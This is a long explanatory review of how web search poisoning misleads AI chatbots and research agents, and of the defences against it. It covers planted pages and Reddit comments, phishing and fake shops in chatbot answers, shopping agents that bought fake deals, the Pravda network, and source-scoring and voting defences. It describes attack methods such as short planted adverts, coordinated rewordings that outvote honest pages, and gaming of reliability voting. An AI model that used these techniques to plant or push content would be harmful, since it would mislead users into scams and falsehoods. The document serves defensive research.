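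The planted page was always last, so it could mislead these models without a high rank. But the overall rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases, because they kept only requests for which the planted page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. In other ways the test was mild, since it used only one planted page, and the model that wrote it hadn't been told to make it persuasive.

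The researchers also varied how many searches GPT-4.1 mini could run. In half of the tests it could stop early, and in the other half it had to run every search allowed.

| Set-up | Up to 3 searches | Up to 6 | Up to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own searches, free to stop | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Own searches, must use all | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, free to stop | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
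| Deep research, must use all | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Allowing more searches barely helped an agent that stopped early, but requiring them helped a lot. However, the planted page appeared only in the first search's results, so later searches returned only genuine results. An attacker whose pages rank for several related queries could reduce that benefit.

A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites had little effect. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to filter the results first roughly halved the planted pages' success rate, although the filter caught only 44.2% of them. So the model could recognise some bad pages when that was its only task, yet often relied on the same kind of page when writing an answer.

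Search can mislead an agent even when nobody is testing or attacking it. In a sample of 8,933 top-ranked results, Dong and colleagues classed 4.3% as content farms or similarly poor sites. They also asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search. Search changed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. In one real case they describe, a developer used code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

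### Comments on trusted pages

An attacker who can't get a new page into the results may be able to add text to a page that is already there. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that agents researching common topics keep returning to the same pages on user-written sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. An attack could require adding as few as 13 words to one such page. Agents retrieved the planted text in 57–76% of runs on a topic and cited it in 38–51% of their reports.

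If the lower figures belong together and the higher ones do too, agents cited the text in about two-thirds of the runs in which they retrieved it. A citation doesn't always mean endorsement, but in the examples from *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026), written for the Russian site SecurityLab, the agents did pass on the advertising. One recommended a restaurant near Austin after reading a short planted advert for it, and an invented dating app also appeared in an answer.

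The Cornell Tech team changed the text on its way to the agent instead of posting on Reddit, which kept the false content away from the public. The experiment therefore measured retrieval and citation, but not whether a comment would last long enough to be indexed. Moderators might delete it, or the search tool might keep using an older copy of the page.

Ignoring pages written by users blocks the attack, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that it also makes the reports worse. Antipov says sites with user-written pages supply almost a quarter of the links in deep-research answers. For questions such as where to eat near Austin, comments from locals may be the best evidence.

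### Live demonstrations

The BBC's Thomas Germain published an article naming himself the champion hot-dog eater among tech journalists, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Because he used a real page and real search tools, he tested all three conditions at once. He writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the trick took only 20 minutes. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says he had received a tip that people were already doing this across the internet. According to Futurism, search optimisation specialist Lily Ray told him that AI chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago.

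Germain's page had no competition, but Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test in which false information competed with official information. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, invented a brand, gave it a website with a list of official answers, and then published a fake investigation of the brand on Medium. Gemini, Grok, Google's AI Mode, Perplexity and Copilot repeated details from the investigation, such as a false founder and location, instead of the official answers. One other assistant never repeated false details, but it never used the official website either.

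This was also an end-to-end test, and its result is more worrying than Germain's because the assistants could have found a better source. However, nobody independent had written about the brand, so the assistants had to decide whether to believe the company's own website or a critical article about it. With a real company, believing the critic is sometimes right.

ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the digital marketing agency Fractl got AI models to recommend an invented company in up to 100% of test runs. That figure is the highest rate, not the average. About half of the brands that the models suggested changed when researchers asked the same question twice, so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence of how often an attack works. Fractl and Ahrefs both sell services to companies that want to be more visible online, so they have a commercial reason to publicise such results.

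### Phishing pages and fake shops

Criminals' pages also appear in answers to ordinary questions. In June 2026, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of large banks and retail brands. Of the 2,905 answers, about 49 (1.7%) contained a malicious link. Perplexity gave the most. In one answer, Copilot's first link led to a page impersonating the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo.

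In Netcraft's 2025 test, 34% of the sites that chatbots gave didn't belong to the brand in the question. That figure included unclaimed addresses that the models had made up, whereas the newer figure of 1.7% counts only pages that attackers controlled, so the fall doesn't mean that chatbots became 20 times safer. Netcraft, which sells protection against these sites, takes the change as a sign that criminals are optimising pages for AI answers. That is plausible, but an ordinary phishing page could also turn up without that effort. Netcraft counted malicious links that reached answers, so its test can't show how many phishing pages the search tools rejected.

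Podqi, which sells brand protection, ran a broader test in September 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

These rates don't measure endorsement, because a site could appear in an answer that warned against it. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without a warning, and 9% advised against it. Risky sites appeared in about 9% of all 6,795 answers, so the chatbots recommended one in about 5% of all answers.

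Podqi defined "risky" broadly, to include shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a scammer could later take over. That definition and Podqi's choice of smaller brands probably explain much of the difference from Netcraft's 1.7%. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands. They were most common, at 16%, in answers about international delivery or regional shops, where the chatbot sometimes invented a regional shop that the brand never had. That can happen without anyone planting a page, so not every case in the test was search poisoning.

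Scammers also exploit brands that have closed their websites. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service that benefits from concern about scams, found cloned shops in ChatGPT's results. Talk Android's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results* says one of the copied brands was Russell & Bromley, a shoe retailer that went bust in January 2026 and became part of Next. People kept searching for the old shop, and scammers put up pages for them to find.

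Endorsing a fake offer costs more when the agent can also pay for it. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models did Christmas shopping over 6,156 runs. All of them except Claude Opus fell for an obviously fake deal at least once, and the overall rate was 37%. The test measures whether agents act on such a deal and doesn't show how often they would come across one.

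### The dispute over the Pravda network

Political groups also publish pages in bulk. Pravda, a Russian propaganda network that NewsGuard exposed, publishes millions of articles a year on about 150 websites, most of them republished pro-Kremlin material. Few people visit the sites, which NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, take as a sign that the intended audience is AI systems. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* presents the network as an example of hostile groups manipulating language models.

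In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and as someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers (12%) linked to one of the network's articles.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and other academics found much lower rates in a small study of four chatbots, which the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* published later that year. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often while disputing its claims. The references were concentrated in answers to questions on topics that mainstream outlets had barely covered, and the academics concluded that chatbots cite the network mainly because of these data voids, not because Russia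 has successfully manipulated them. They also criticised NewsGuard for using prompts designed to produce false answers.

The prompts probably explain a good part of the gap. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the falsehood or asked for help spreading it, and a chatbot that goes along with such a prompt may be deferring to the user rather than to a Pravda page. The two studies are much closer on how often a Pravda site appeared (12% and 8%) than on how often the chatbot repeated a false claim (33% and 5%). They also used different chatbots and questions, so the prompts may not be the only reason for the gap. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells its ratings to AI companies.

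The two explanations can both be true. The network's owners may intend to influence AI systems, and their pages may succeed mostly where there is nothing better to cite. Publishing millions of articles on a wide range of subjects is a good way to fill data voids. Researchers could test this by asking neutral questions about a claim before and after reliable outlets cover it. If the Pravda citations disappeared once better pages existed, the shortage of reliable pages would be the main cause of those citations.

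A newer case has clearer evidence of intent than of effect. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank, which published about a hundred reports and more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. *The Guardian* called the project an effort to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. For that to work, search tools would have to return the reports and chatbots would have to rely on them, and the number of reports doesn't show whether either happened.

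### How companies have responded

So far, AI companies have mostly responded to particular complaints. OpenAI removed some of the fake shops from ChatGPT's shopping results after people reported them, according to Talk Android. This protects later customers, but scammers can copy a shop again at another address. When Podqi published its results, Google and OpenAI said they were continuing to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate, Antipov reports.

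The share of answers with risky sites in Podqi's test fell from 12% to 7% between its two rounds in September. The companies may have improved their filters, but two rounds a few weeks apart are not enough to establish a trend.

Websites that host other people's writing also have to deal with planted text. Reddit told reporters that it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns, and that it may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to prove that a person is behind them. This could stop someone who runs hundreds of accounts, but it would do much less against one real person who adds a few words of advertising to an ordinary comment. The Cornell team of Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov expects moderators to find those few words much harder to spot than a long advert, and found that simple software for detecting unusual text didn't reliably identify them.

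## Scoring sources separately from relevance

A search tool that ranks pages mainly by relevance will return a planted page if it matches the query well. Some designs therefore use relevance to find pages, then give each source a separate reliability score that determines how much weight it gets.

Suppose the two blogs about drinking water with meals score 0.9 for relevance and Mayo Clinic's page scores 0.8. All three are on topic, so the agent keeps them and stops using the relevance scores. If each blog scores 0.2 for reliability and Mayo Clinic scores 0.9, Mayo Clinic outweighs the blogs' combined 0.4. An agent that only counted pages would favor the blogs because there are two of them.

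### Where the scores come from

People can rate sources directly, as Media Bias/Fact Check does for news outlets. But these ratings also need checking, since they put Wikipedia below bing.com in the audit by Zhang and colleagues. Ordinary readers may do worse. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025), readers rated the sources of pages about disputed claims. They rated about 96% of the mainstream news sources as neutral or better, although expert raters considered 30% of those sources unreliable. The readers may have trusted familiar names, but the experts could also be wrong about some outlets.

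Because nobody can rate the whole web by hand, *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed that experts check a small set of "seed" sites and that links carry trust outwards from them. TrustRank works like PageRank, which models a person clicking links at random, except that this person jumps back only to the seeds. A ring of spam sites that link to each other gets no trust unless a trusted site links to one of them. With fewer than 200 seed sites, the method filtered spam out of a significant part of the web, as indexed by the search engine AltaVista.

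TrustRank's scores depend heavily on the choice of seeds. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison pointed out that the seeds may cover some topics badly and that the method favours larger communities. They divided the seeds by topic, calculated a trust score for each topic, and combined the scores. Even so, TrustRank was a defence against spam. A sincere blogger who is wrong about digestion isn't a spammer, and trusted sites may well link to her.

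Accuracy can also be scored without using links. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google used software to extract factual claims from web pages, and gave high scores to sources with few false claims. A page shouldn't lose trust because the software misread it, such as by taking a drug dose from the wrong row of a table, so their statistical model estimated the software's errors and the sources' errors together. They applied it to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages. A manual check of some results supported the scores.

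This approach can give a small, accurate site a good score even if few people link to it, as long as the site states enough facts to check. But a good record on one kind of fact may be weak evidence of accuracy on another. For example, a wellness site could list hundreds of correct calorie counts and still be wrong about stomach acid.

### Judging a page by its address

A language model can rate any site quickly, including sites that no human has rated. In AuthorityBench, Yao and colleagues tested how well this works. They wrote 120 yes/no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D effectively prevents heart disease and cancer. For each question, they used Bing to collect ten pages from a deliberate mix of sites with high and low PageRank scores.

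A model scored all ten pages from 0 to 9 for relevance to the question, usefulness for answering it, or authority of the source. It then answered using only the one, three or five highest-scoring pages. When scoring authority, it saw only the web addresses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the range across the three cut-offs.

| Model | No filter | Relevance | Usefulness | Authority |
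|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 48.3–51.7 | 51.7–58.3 | 66.7–69.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 45.0–51.7 | 60.0–66.7 | 73.3–76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 58.3–63.3 | 60.0–65.0 | 68.3–70.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 37.5–41.7 | 49.2–52.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 42.5–55.0 | 48.3–51.7 | 63.3–71.8 |

Filtering by authority helped every model at every cut-off. In the best case, Qwen3-14B got 92 questions right instead of 70. Filtering by relevance helped only Qwen3-32B. Bing had already chosen the pages for relevance, so filtering by relevance again may mostly have removed useful pages.

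The models also had the addresses in the runs without a filter. Qwen3-14B could therefore pick out good addresses when that was its only task, but made poor use of them when it answered directly from all ten pages. Other researchers found a similar gap between how models rate sources and how they use them.

With 120 questions, a single answer changes the result by 0.8 points, so the differences between the cut-offs mean little. The test also favored the authority filter, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which low-authority sites often mislead people and made sure the pages included such sites. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary searches. All five models were fairly small, and the Qwen models answered with reasoning mode turned off.

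This part of the benchmark counts correct answers, so it doesn't depend on PageRank being a good measure of authority. The rest relies on measures of prominence. Yao and colleagues compared the models' ratings of 10,000 web domains with PageRank, and their ratings of 22,000 basketball players, films and songs with the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page on each. That number shows how famous a player is, but fame doesn't make his claims about vitamins reliable.

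Showing the models text from the sites often made their ratings agree less with PageRank. When Qwen3-32B scored ten domains together, the correlation between its ranking and PageRank's fell from 0.74 to 0.63 (1 means the same order). For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues suggest that long, varied texts interfere with the models' ratings and that authority doesn't depend on style. But agreement would also fall if a model gave a heavily linked site a lower rating because the page it was shown was badly sourced.

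The text helped when two sites had similar PageRank scores. Qwen3-14B picked the higher-scoring site 52% of the time without text and 84% with it. Some other models scored well below 50% without text, which is worse than guessing, so a quirk in the test may have exaggerated their gains.

In some cases where the models disagree with PageRank, the models seem to be right. Qwen3-32B gave 9 out of 9 to a regional education department in China that had a PageRank score of only 2, and Yao and colleagues think the model was right. They also report that models overrated well-known platforms such as Spotify, which had a PageRank of 0 in their data. Since so many sites link to Spotify, that 0 looks more like missing data than a measurement.

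Scoring by address has two other weaknesses. First, it gives everyone who writes on a site the same score, so a few words of planted advertising on Reddit would score as high as the rest of Reddit. Scam pages on hacked government websites would score even higher, since the models gave government addresses close to the maximum. Second, new and specialist sites may score too low. Yao and colleagues note that a respected academic blog can have a lower PageRank than a news aggregator, and a model's training data can't include the reputation of a site that appeared after training.

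### Labels and descriptions in the prompt

A system can keep every page and tell the model how far to trust each one. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this by labelling text as high, medium or low credibility. They call the method credibility-aware generation. With each level written as a number from 1 to 3, the label for a page is:

label = min(max(relevance − age penalty, 1), source reliability)

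A highly relevant, up-to-date blog post from an unreliable source gets min(3, 1) = 1, or "low". A fairly relevant page from a reliable hospital gets min(2, 3) = 2, or "medium". The formula doesn't keep relevance and reliability fully separate, because a model could receive a "low" score for either an unreliable source or an off-topic page.

Models made limited use of these labels without special training. Pan and colleagues therefore trained them in three steps:

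1. They took existing sets of questions and documents, and labelled the documents and sentences by how well they matched the question.
2. They gave GPT-3.5 each question with its labelled text and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account.
3. They fine-tuned smaller models to produce explanations like these.

One test had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. In the hardest version, three out of four articles were fakes that a language model had written to support a wrong answer. The fakes always counted as unreliable sources and the genuine articles as reliable ones.

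| Model | Correct without labels | Correct with labels | Correct with labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

Not all of the improvement came from learning to use labels. Pan and colleagues also trained a LLaMA 2 7B model on the same questions without labels or explanations. When they gave it labels, it got 38.3% right, only about 6 points less than the model with the full training.

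Better labels may help more than better training. On a set of questions that require combining several documents, the trained 7B model scored 34.0% with labels from a search tool and 62.6% with perfect labels. Those labels measured relevance, but a system that uses reliability scores presumably also depends on how accurate those scores are. More precise scores aren't necessarily better. Untrained models did worse with scores from 0 to 9 than with three levels in 12 of 16 comparisons.

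Discarding the pages labelled "low" had mixed results. ChatGPT scored 29.1% on the fake news questions when Pan and colleagues discarded these pages and 40.8% when they kept them and showed the labels. On questions affected by outdated news, it scored higher when the pages were discarded (76.9% against 67.3%). The lower score on fake news is surprising, and may be because genuine articles that matched the question poorly were also labelled "low".

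Ge and colleagues gave models a written description of each source instead of a one-word label. Their dataset, CONFACT, has 611 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged and on which Google's results conflicted. The descriptions came from Media Bias/Fact Check and covered an outlet's bias and factual record. Ge and colleagues compared adding them to the prompt with two other uses of the same ratings. One removed pages from sources with low ratings. The other changed which paragraphs the model received, by ranking them with:

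score = relevance + 0.8 × credibility

About 80% of the claims were false, so a model could get about 80% right by always answering "no". The table therefore reports macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights performance on true and false claims equally.

| Model | No source ratings | Removing low-rated sources | Adding credibility to the ranking | Descriptions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
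| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1 | 66.3 | 62.8 | 68.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 73.1 |

Descriptions in the prompt worked best, but the gains were only about 2 points. When the models reasoned step by step, descriptions raised Mistral's score from 71.5 to 73.9 and left Llama's almost unchanged. Gains this small could be partly due to chance.

Adding credibility to the ranking lowered both scores. Ge and colleagues explain that the most credible sources don't always have the most useful evidence. If credibility is given a weight of 0.8, a paragraph that scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for credibility totals 1.14. A paragraph that barely addresses the claim, scoring 0.5 for relevance and 0.9 for credibility, ranks higher with 1.22. This is a reason to keep relevance and credibility scores separate.

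Many sources had no rating, so Ge and colleagues also had a language model research them and write descriptions. The descriptions brought no clear benefit over the human ratings alone, and a wrong rating can do more damage than none. In one case, the description wrongly called the site Tax Research UK highly reliable. The model then relied on that site instead of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, and gave the wrong answer about whether Britain's deficit had fallen under the Conservatives.

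Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that they gave each source one fixed rating, although a source's reliability can vary by subject and over time. For example, a newspaper with excellent political reporters may print careless health stories.

### Reducing attention to doubtful pages

A label works only if the model uses it. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead changes how the model processes the text. As a language model writes each word, its "attention heads" determine how much information it draws from each part of the input. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 of these heads.

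CrAM first finds the heads that do most to spread false information. Deng and colleagues took 100 questions, each with one false document that supported a wrong answer. They measured how likely the model was to give that answer, then blocked one head's attention to the false document and measured again:

effect of head = probability of wrong answer before − probability after

They chose the heads with the largest effects, using another 100 questions to decide how many to include. When the model answers a new question, CrAM rescales each document's credibility score s:

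multiplier = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It then multiplies the chosen heads' attention to each document by this number and rescales the results to add up to 1 again. Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to a blog, 30% to Mayo Clinic and 20% to the user's question. If the blog scores 2 for credibility and Mayo Clinic scores 8, the blog's multiplier is 0 and Mayo Clinic's is 1. The question keeps its full weight, so after rescaling, the head gives the blog nothing, Mayo Clinic 60% and the question 40%.

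The lowest-scoring document always gets a multiplier of 0, even if its score is good. If documents from two hospitals scored 8 and 9, the chosen heads would not attend to the one that scored 8 at all, though the other heads still could.

Deng and colleagues tested CrAM with four Wikipedia passages and one false document, using either perfect credibility scores or scores from GPT-3.5. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B correctly answered trivia questions from TriviaQA.

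| Method | Perfect scores | GPT-3.5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Scores in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Discarding low-scoring documents | Not tested | 57.7% |
| CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% |

CrAM clearly did better than putting the scores in the prompt, but its advantage over discarding documents was smaller. With GPT-3.5's scores, CrAM beat discarding by 1.4 to 4.5 points across three models and two sets of questions. With perfect scores, discarding would leave only the four Wikipedia passages. Llama answered 64.3% of questions correctly with those passages, almost exactly the same as with CrAM.

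Choosing the right heads was important. With perfect scores, changing all 1,024 heads reduced Llama's accuracy from 64.4% to 51.5%. CrAM also requires access to the model's internal workings, so a developer could use it with an open model but not with a commercial model that they can reach only by sending it text.

CrAM doesn't provide a way to get reliable scores. GPT-3.5 rated individual documents, so a well-written false page could get a high score, and CrAM would then give that page more attention.

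### Weighting votes by reliability

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, combined estimating reliability and using it in one system, RA-RAG. It needs no human ratings. Instead, it cross-checks the sources against each other on a set of test questions:

1. A model answers each test question from one source at a time, and replies "I don't know" if that source has nothing relevant. Software groups answers that mean the same thing.
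2. The sources vote on each question, at first with equal weights, and the winning answer counts as correct.
3. Each source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that matched the winners. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer.
4. The source gets a new voting weight, v, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the weights settle.

With N sources, the weight is:

v = N × w − 1

For a new question, RA-RAG chooses the answer with the largest total weight. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, RA-RAG searched six sources for the start date of the eighth season of the television series *Shameless*, and three contained no answer.

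| Answer | Estimated reliability (w) | Weight (6w − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| November 2018 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| November 2017 | 0.89 | 4.34 |

November 2018 wins an unweighted vote by two to one, but the correct answer, November 2017, wins the weighted vote by 4.34 to 1.48.

Hwang and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B with nine artificial sources. Good sources gave accurate information 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. Each source had documents on only about 60% of the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

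| Method | 1 bad source | 5 bad sources | 7 bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 61.2 | 40.9 | 29.4 |
| Equal votes | 74.0 | 55.7 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| Weighted votes using true reliability | 74.5 | 67.0 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did about as well as a system that knew each source's true reliability. Surprisingly, cross-checking worked even when seven of the nine sources were bad. The bad sources didn't outvote the good ones at the start because Hwang and colleagues had each bad source pick one of nine wrong answers at random. Bad sources therefore rarely agreed with each other, while good sources nearly always did.

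Attackers who plant pages can make them agree. Suppose five bad sources give the same false answer to every test question and two good sources give the true one. The bad sources win the first vote on every question, so their reliability is 1 and their weight is 7 × 1 − 1 = 6. The good sources have a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. Further rounds won't change these scores, and RA-RAG will keep giving the attackers' sources more weight. Copy detection won't help if the attackers word each page differently.

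When a system settles disagreements between sources by weighted vote, a source that is right when most others are wrong loses the vote and carries less weight in later ones. A new source has no record until the system has checked it.

RA-RAG still needs relevant sources. To save money, it goes through sources from most to least reliable and stops once four have answered. With 1,000 sources, this cut the cost per question from 9.6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 68.9% when Hwang and colleagues used the four most reliable sources without checking whether they had anything relevant.

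They also tested the reliability estimates on real sources, using Google News to check claims by two politicians and posts by an X account that shares breaking news.

| Source | Share of claims that were true | RA-RAG's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Politician B | 60.6% | 53.9% |
| Account on X | 73.8% | 66.0% |

The estimates are fairly close, but the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and Google News may have returned published fact-checks of the same claims. Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims that seem doubtful, so the figures aren't a fair measure of how often the politicians tell the truth. Any score based on past accuracy depends on which claims people check.

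Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that cross-checking is difficult on specialised topics, where few other sources exist. They also warn that a reliable source may suddenly publish falsehoods, for example after someone hacks its account. Until the next update, RA-RAG would give the hacker's claims the same weight as the real owner's.

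## Voting, allowed-site lists and signed origin

Other designs don't score sources. They use rules outside the model to limit what a page can do, however convincing the model finds it.

### One page, one vote

When a model reads ten pages together, one planted page can change how it treats the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed RobustRAG to prevent this. The model answers the question from each page alone, or replies "I don't know" if that page doesn't help. Software then combines the answers.

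For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a majority vote. Suppose a user asks whether drinking water with meals slows digestion, and the search tool returns ten pages.

| Planted pages saying "yes" | Honest pages saying "no" | Pages with no answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | Yes |

A planted page gets only one vote, even if it contains a persuasive argument or a hidden command to ignore every other page, so an attacker needs more pages to gain more votes.

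Xiang and colleagues can also prove that some answers are safe. They count only the votes of the honest pages that would remain after an attack, and apply this rule:

the answer is safe if votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > number of planted pages

With three planted pages, the honest votes are five for "no" and none for "yes". The gap of five is larger than the number of planted pages, so nothing the attacker writes on them can change the result. Honest mistakes reduce this protection. If the two unhelpful pages repeated the myth about digestion, the gap would be only 5 − 2 = 3, and the planted pages could force a tie.

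The rule also protects wrong answers, such as a myth that most of the honest pages repeat.

Voting is harder when answers are free text, because software has to recognise that "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" agree. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the pages. Another version has the model predict the next word from each page separately, then adds up the probabilities, so no page can add more than 1 to any word's total.

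The keyword version can be weaker than a majority vote. For short answers, a keyword has to appear in at least this many answers:

threshold = min(0.2 × number of pages that gave an answer, 3)

In the example with three planted pages, eight pages gave an answer, so the threshold is 1.6 and a keyword needs to appear only twice. The planted pages' keywords would pass, and the model would have to choose between them and those from the honest pages without the counts. This setting suits the case Xiang and colleagues mostly tested, with one planted page among ten.

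In that case, the Mistral 7B model answered 81% of multiple-choice news questions correctly without an attack, and the right answer was guaranteed for 71%. On open questions, the right answer was guaranteed for 26% to 38%, depending on the model, the question set and the version of RobustRAG. In a test with a real attack, a false passage misled undefended Mistral on 80% of open news questions, and the keyword version of RobustRAG reduced this to 15%. Each set had at most 100 questions. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

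The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which is a much stronger assurance than surviving a few test attacks. RobustRAG also deals with both errors in this setting, because a page gains nothing from ranking first and gets only one vote for appearing in the results.

The main drawback is that the model can't combine pages. If one page names a company's founder and another gives her birthplace, neither page alone can answer "Where was the company's founder born?" *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that splits a false argument across two documents. Voting document by document made the attack less successful but clearly reduced accuracy on questions that require several documents. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. Their software can also put pages into small groups, and groups of three removed a 7-point loss of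 accuracy in one test. But one planted page can then spoil the answer from its whole group.

### Many pages from one author

RobustRAG's guarantee holds only up to a set number of planted pages, regardless of how many people planted them. With a language model, one person can write six pages almost as easily as one. Xiang and colleagues assume that a search engine will keep most of an attacker's pages out of the top results. This is plausible for a popular query but not for a data void, where there may be no legitimate pages to outvote the attacker's.

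Even an ordinary search may return few useful pages. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) collected Google results for three sets of questions. On average, only 19% to 31% of the results for a question contained the correct answer word for word. That amounts to two or three votes out of ten, so three planted pages could tie or win. These results were short snippets, and full pages would probably contain the answer more often.

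Reading more pages can help an agent resist planted content. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), voting passage by passage reduced an attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages, and to 31.4% with ten. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) also supports retrieving more documents, because this lowers the share that the attacker planted. Retrieving more stops lowering that share once the attacker publishes enough pages to match.

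Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested a coordinated attack in which a model wrote three passages for each question, all supporting the same false answer in different words. In 52.9% of cases, all three were among the five passages selected for a Qwen2.5 7B model to read. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against simplified versions of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which gave identical results in this test.

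| Planted passages among the five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% |
| 2 | 51.9% |
| 3 | 59.1% |

Two planted passages often won because the other three didn't agree on an answer. Overall, the defences reduced the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 51.2%, but they also reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6% when there was no attack. Li and colleagues had put the planted passages straight into a shortlist of candidates, which made the attack easier. When the passages had to get through the full search, all three reached the model only 19.9% of the time, and the defences reduced the success rate from 51.3% to 41.7%.

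The guarantees apply only when enough honest pages give useful, consistent answers. None of this contradicts them, but it shows how easily a small attack can stop a system from meeting those conditions.

Li and colleagues' own defence, CoordGuard, deletes groups of passages that are unusually close in meaning to the question and to each other. This cut the attack success rate to 16.7%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%, because genuine passages about the same fact also resemble each other. A more cautious setting kept accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed. CoordGuard also misses the planted passage when there is only one.

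When the researchers then let the attacker choose wordings that looked less suspicious to CoordGuard, the attacker's success rate rose only from 18.0% to 21.9%. That is encouraging, but they didn't test an attacker who optimises against the whole system.

Voting may help an attacker who has a majority. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave Qwen2.5 72B ten passages to read together. Six supported a false answer, two supported the right one and two were filler. The model gave the false answer 22.8% of the time when the six were worded differently, and 4.0% when they were nearly identical. It often gave a different wrong answer or declined to answer. If the model had answered from each passage separately, and each time given the answer that passage supported, the attacker would have won every vote six to two.

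### Using rank as a reliability signal

In a footnote, Xiang and colleagues reject search rank as evidence because attackers can manipulate it. Three of them later worked on ReliabilityRAG, which deliberately uses rank.

Shen and colleagues argue that search companies have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation and favour credible sites. A seller who wants an AI answer to recommend their car must first get past those defences, and ranking first is much harder than ranking fiftieth. A system that treats the results as an unordered set loses this protection, which is the best argument against simply hiding ranks from an agent.

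ReliabilityRAG works in four steps:

1. The model answers from each page alone, and the software drops pages that produce "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The software finds the largest group of pages with no contradictions. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages.
4. The main model reads the chosen pages together and writes the answer.

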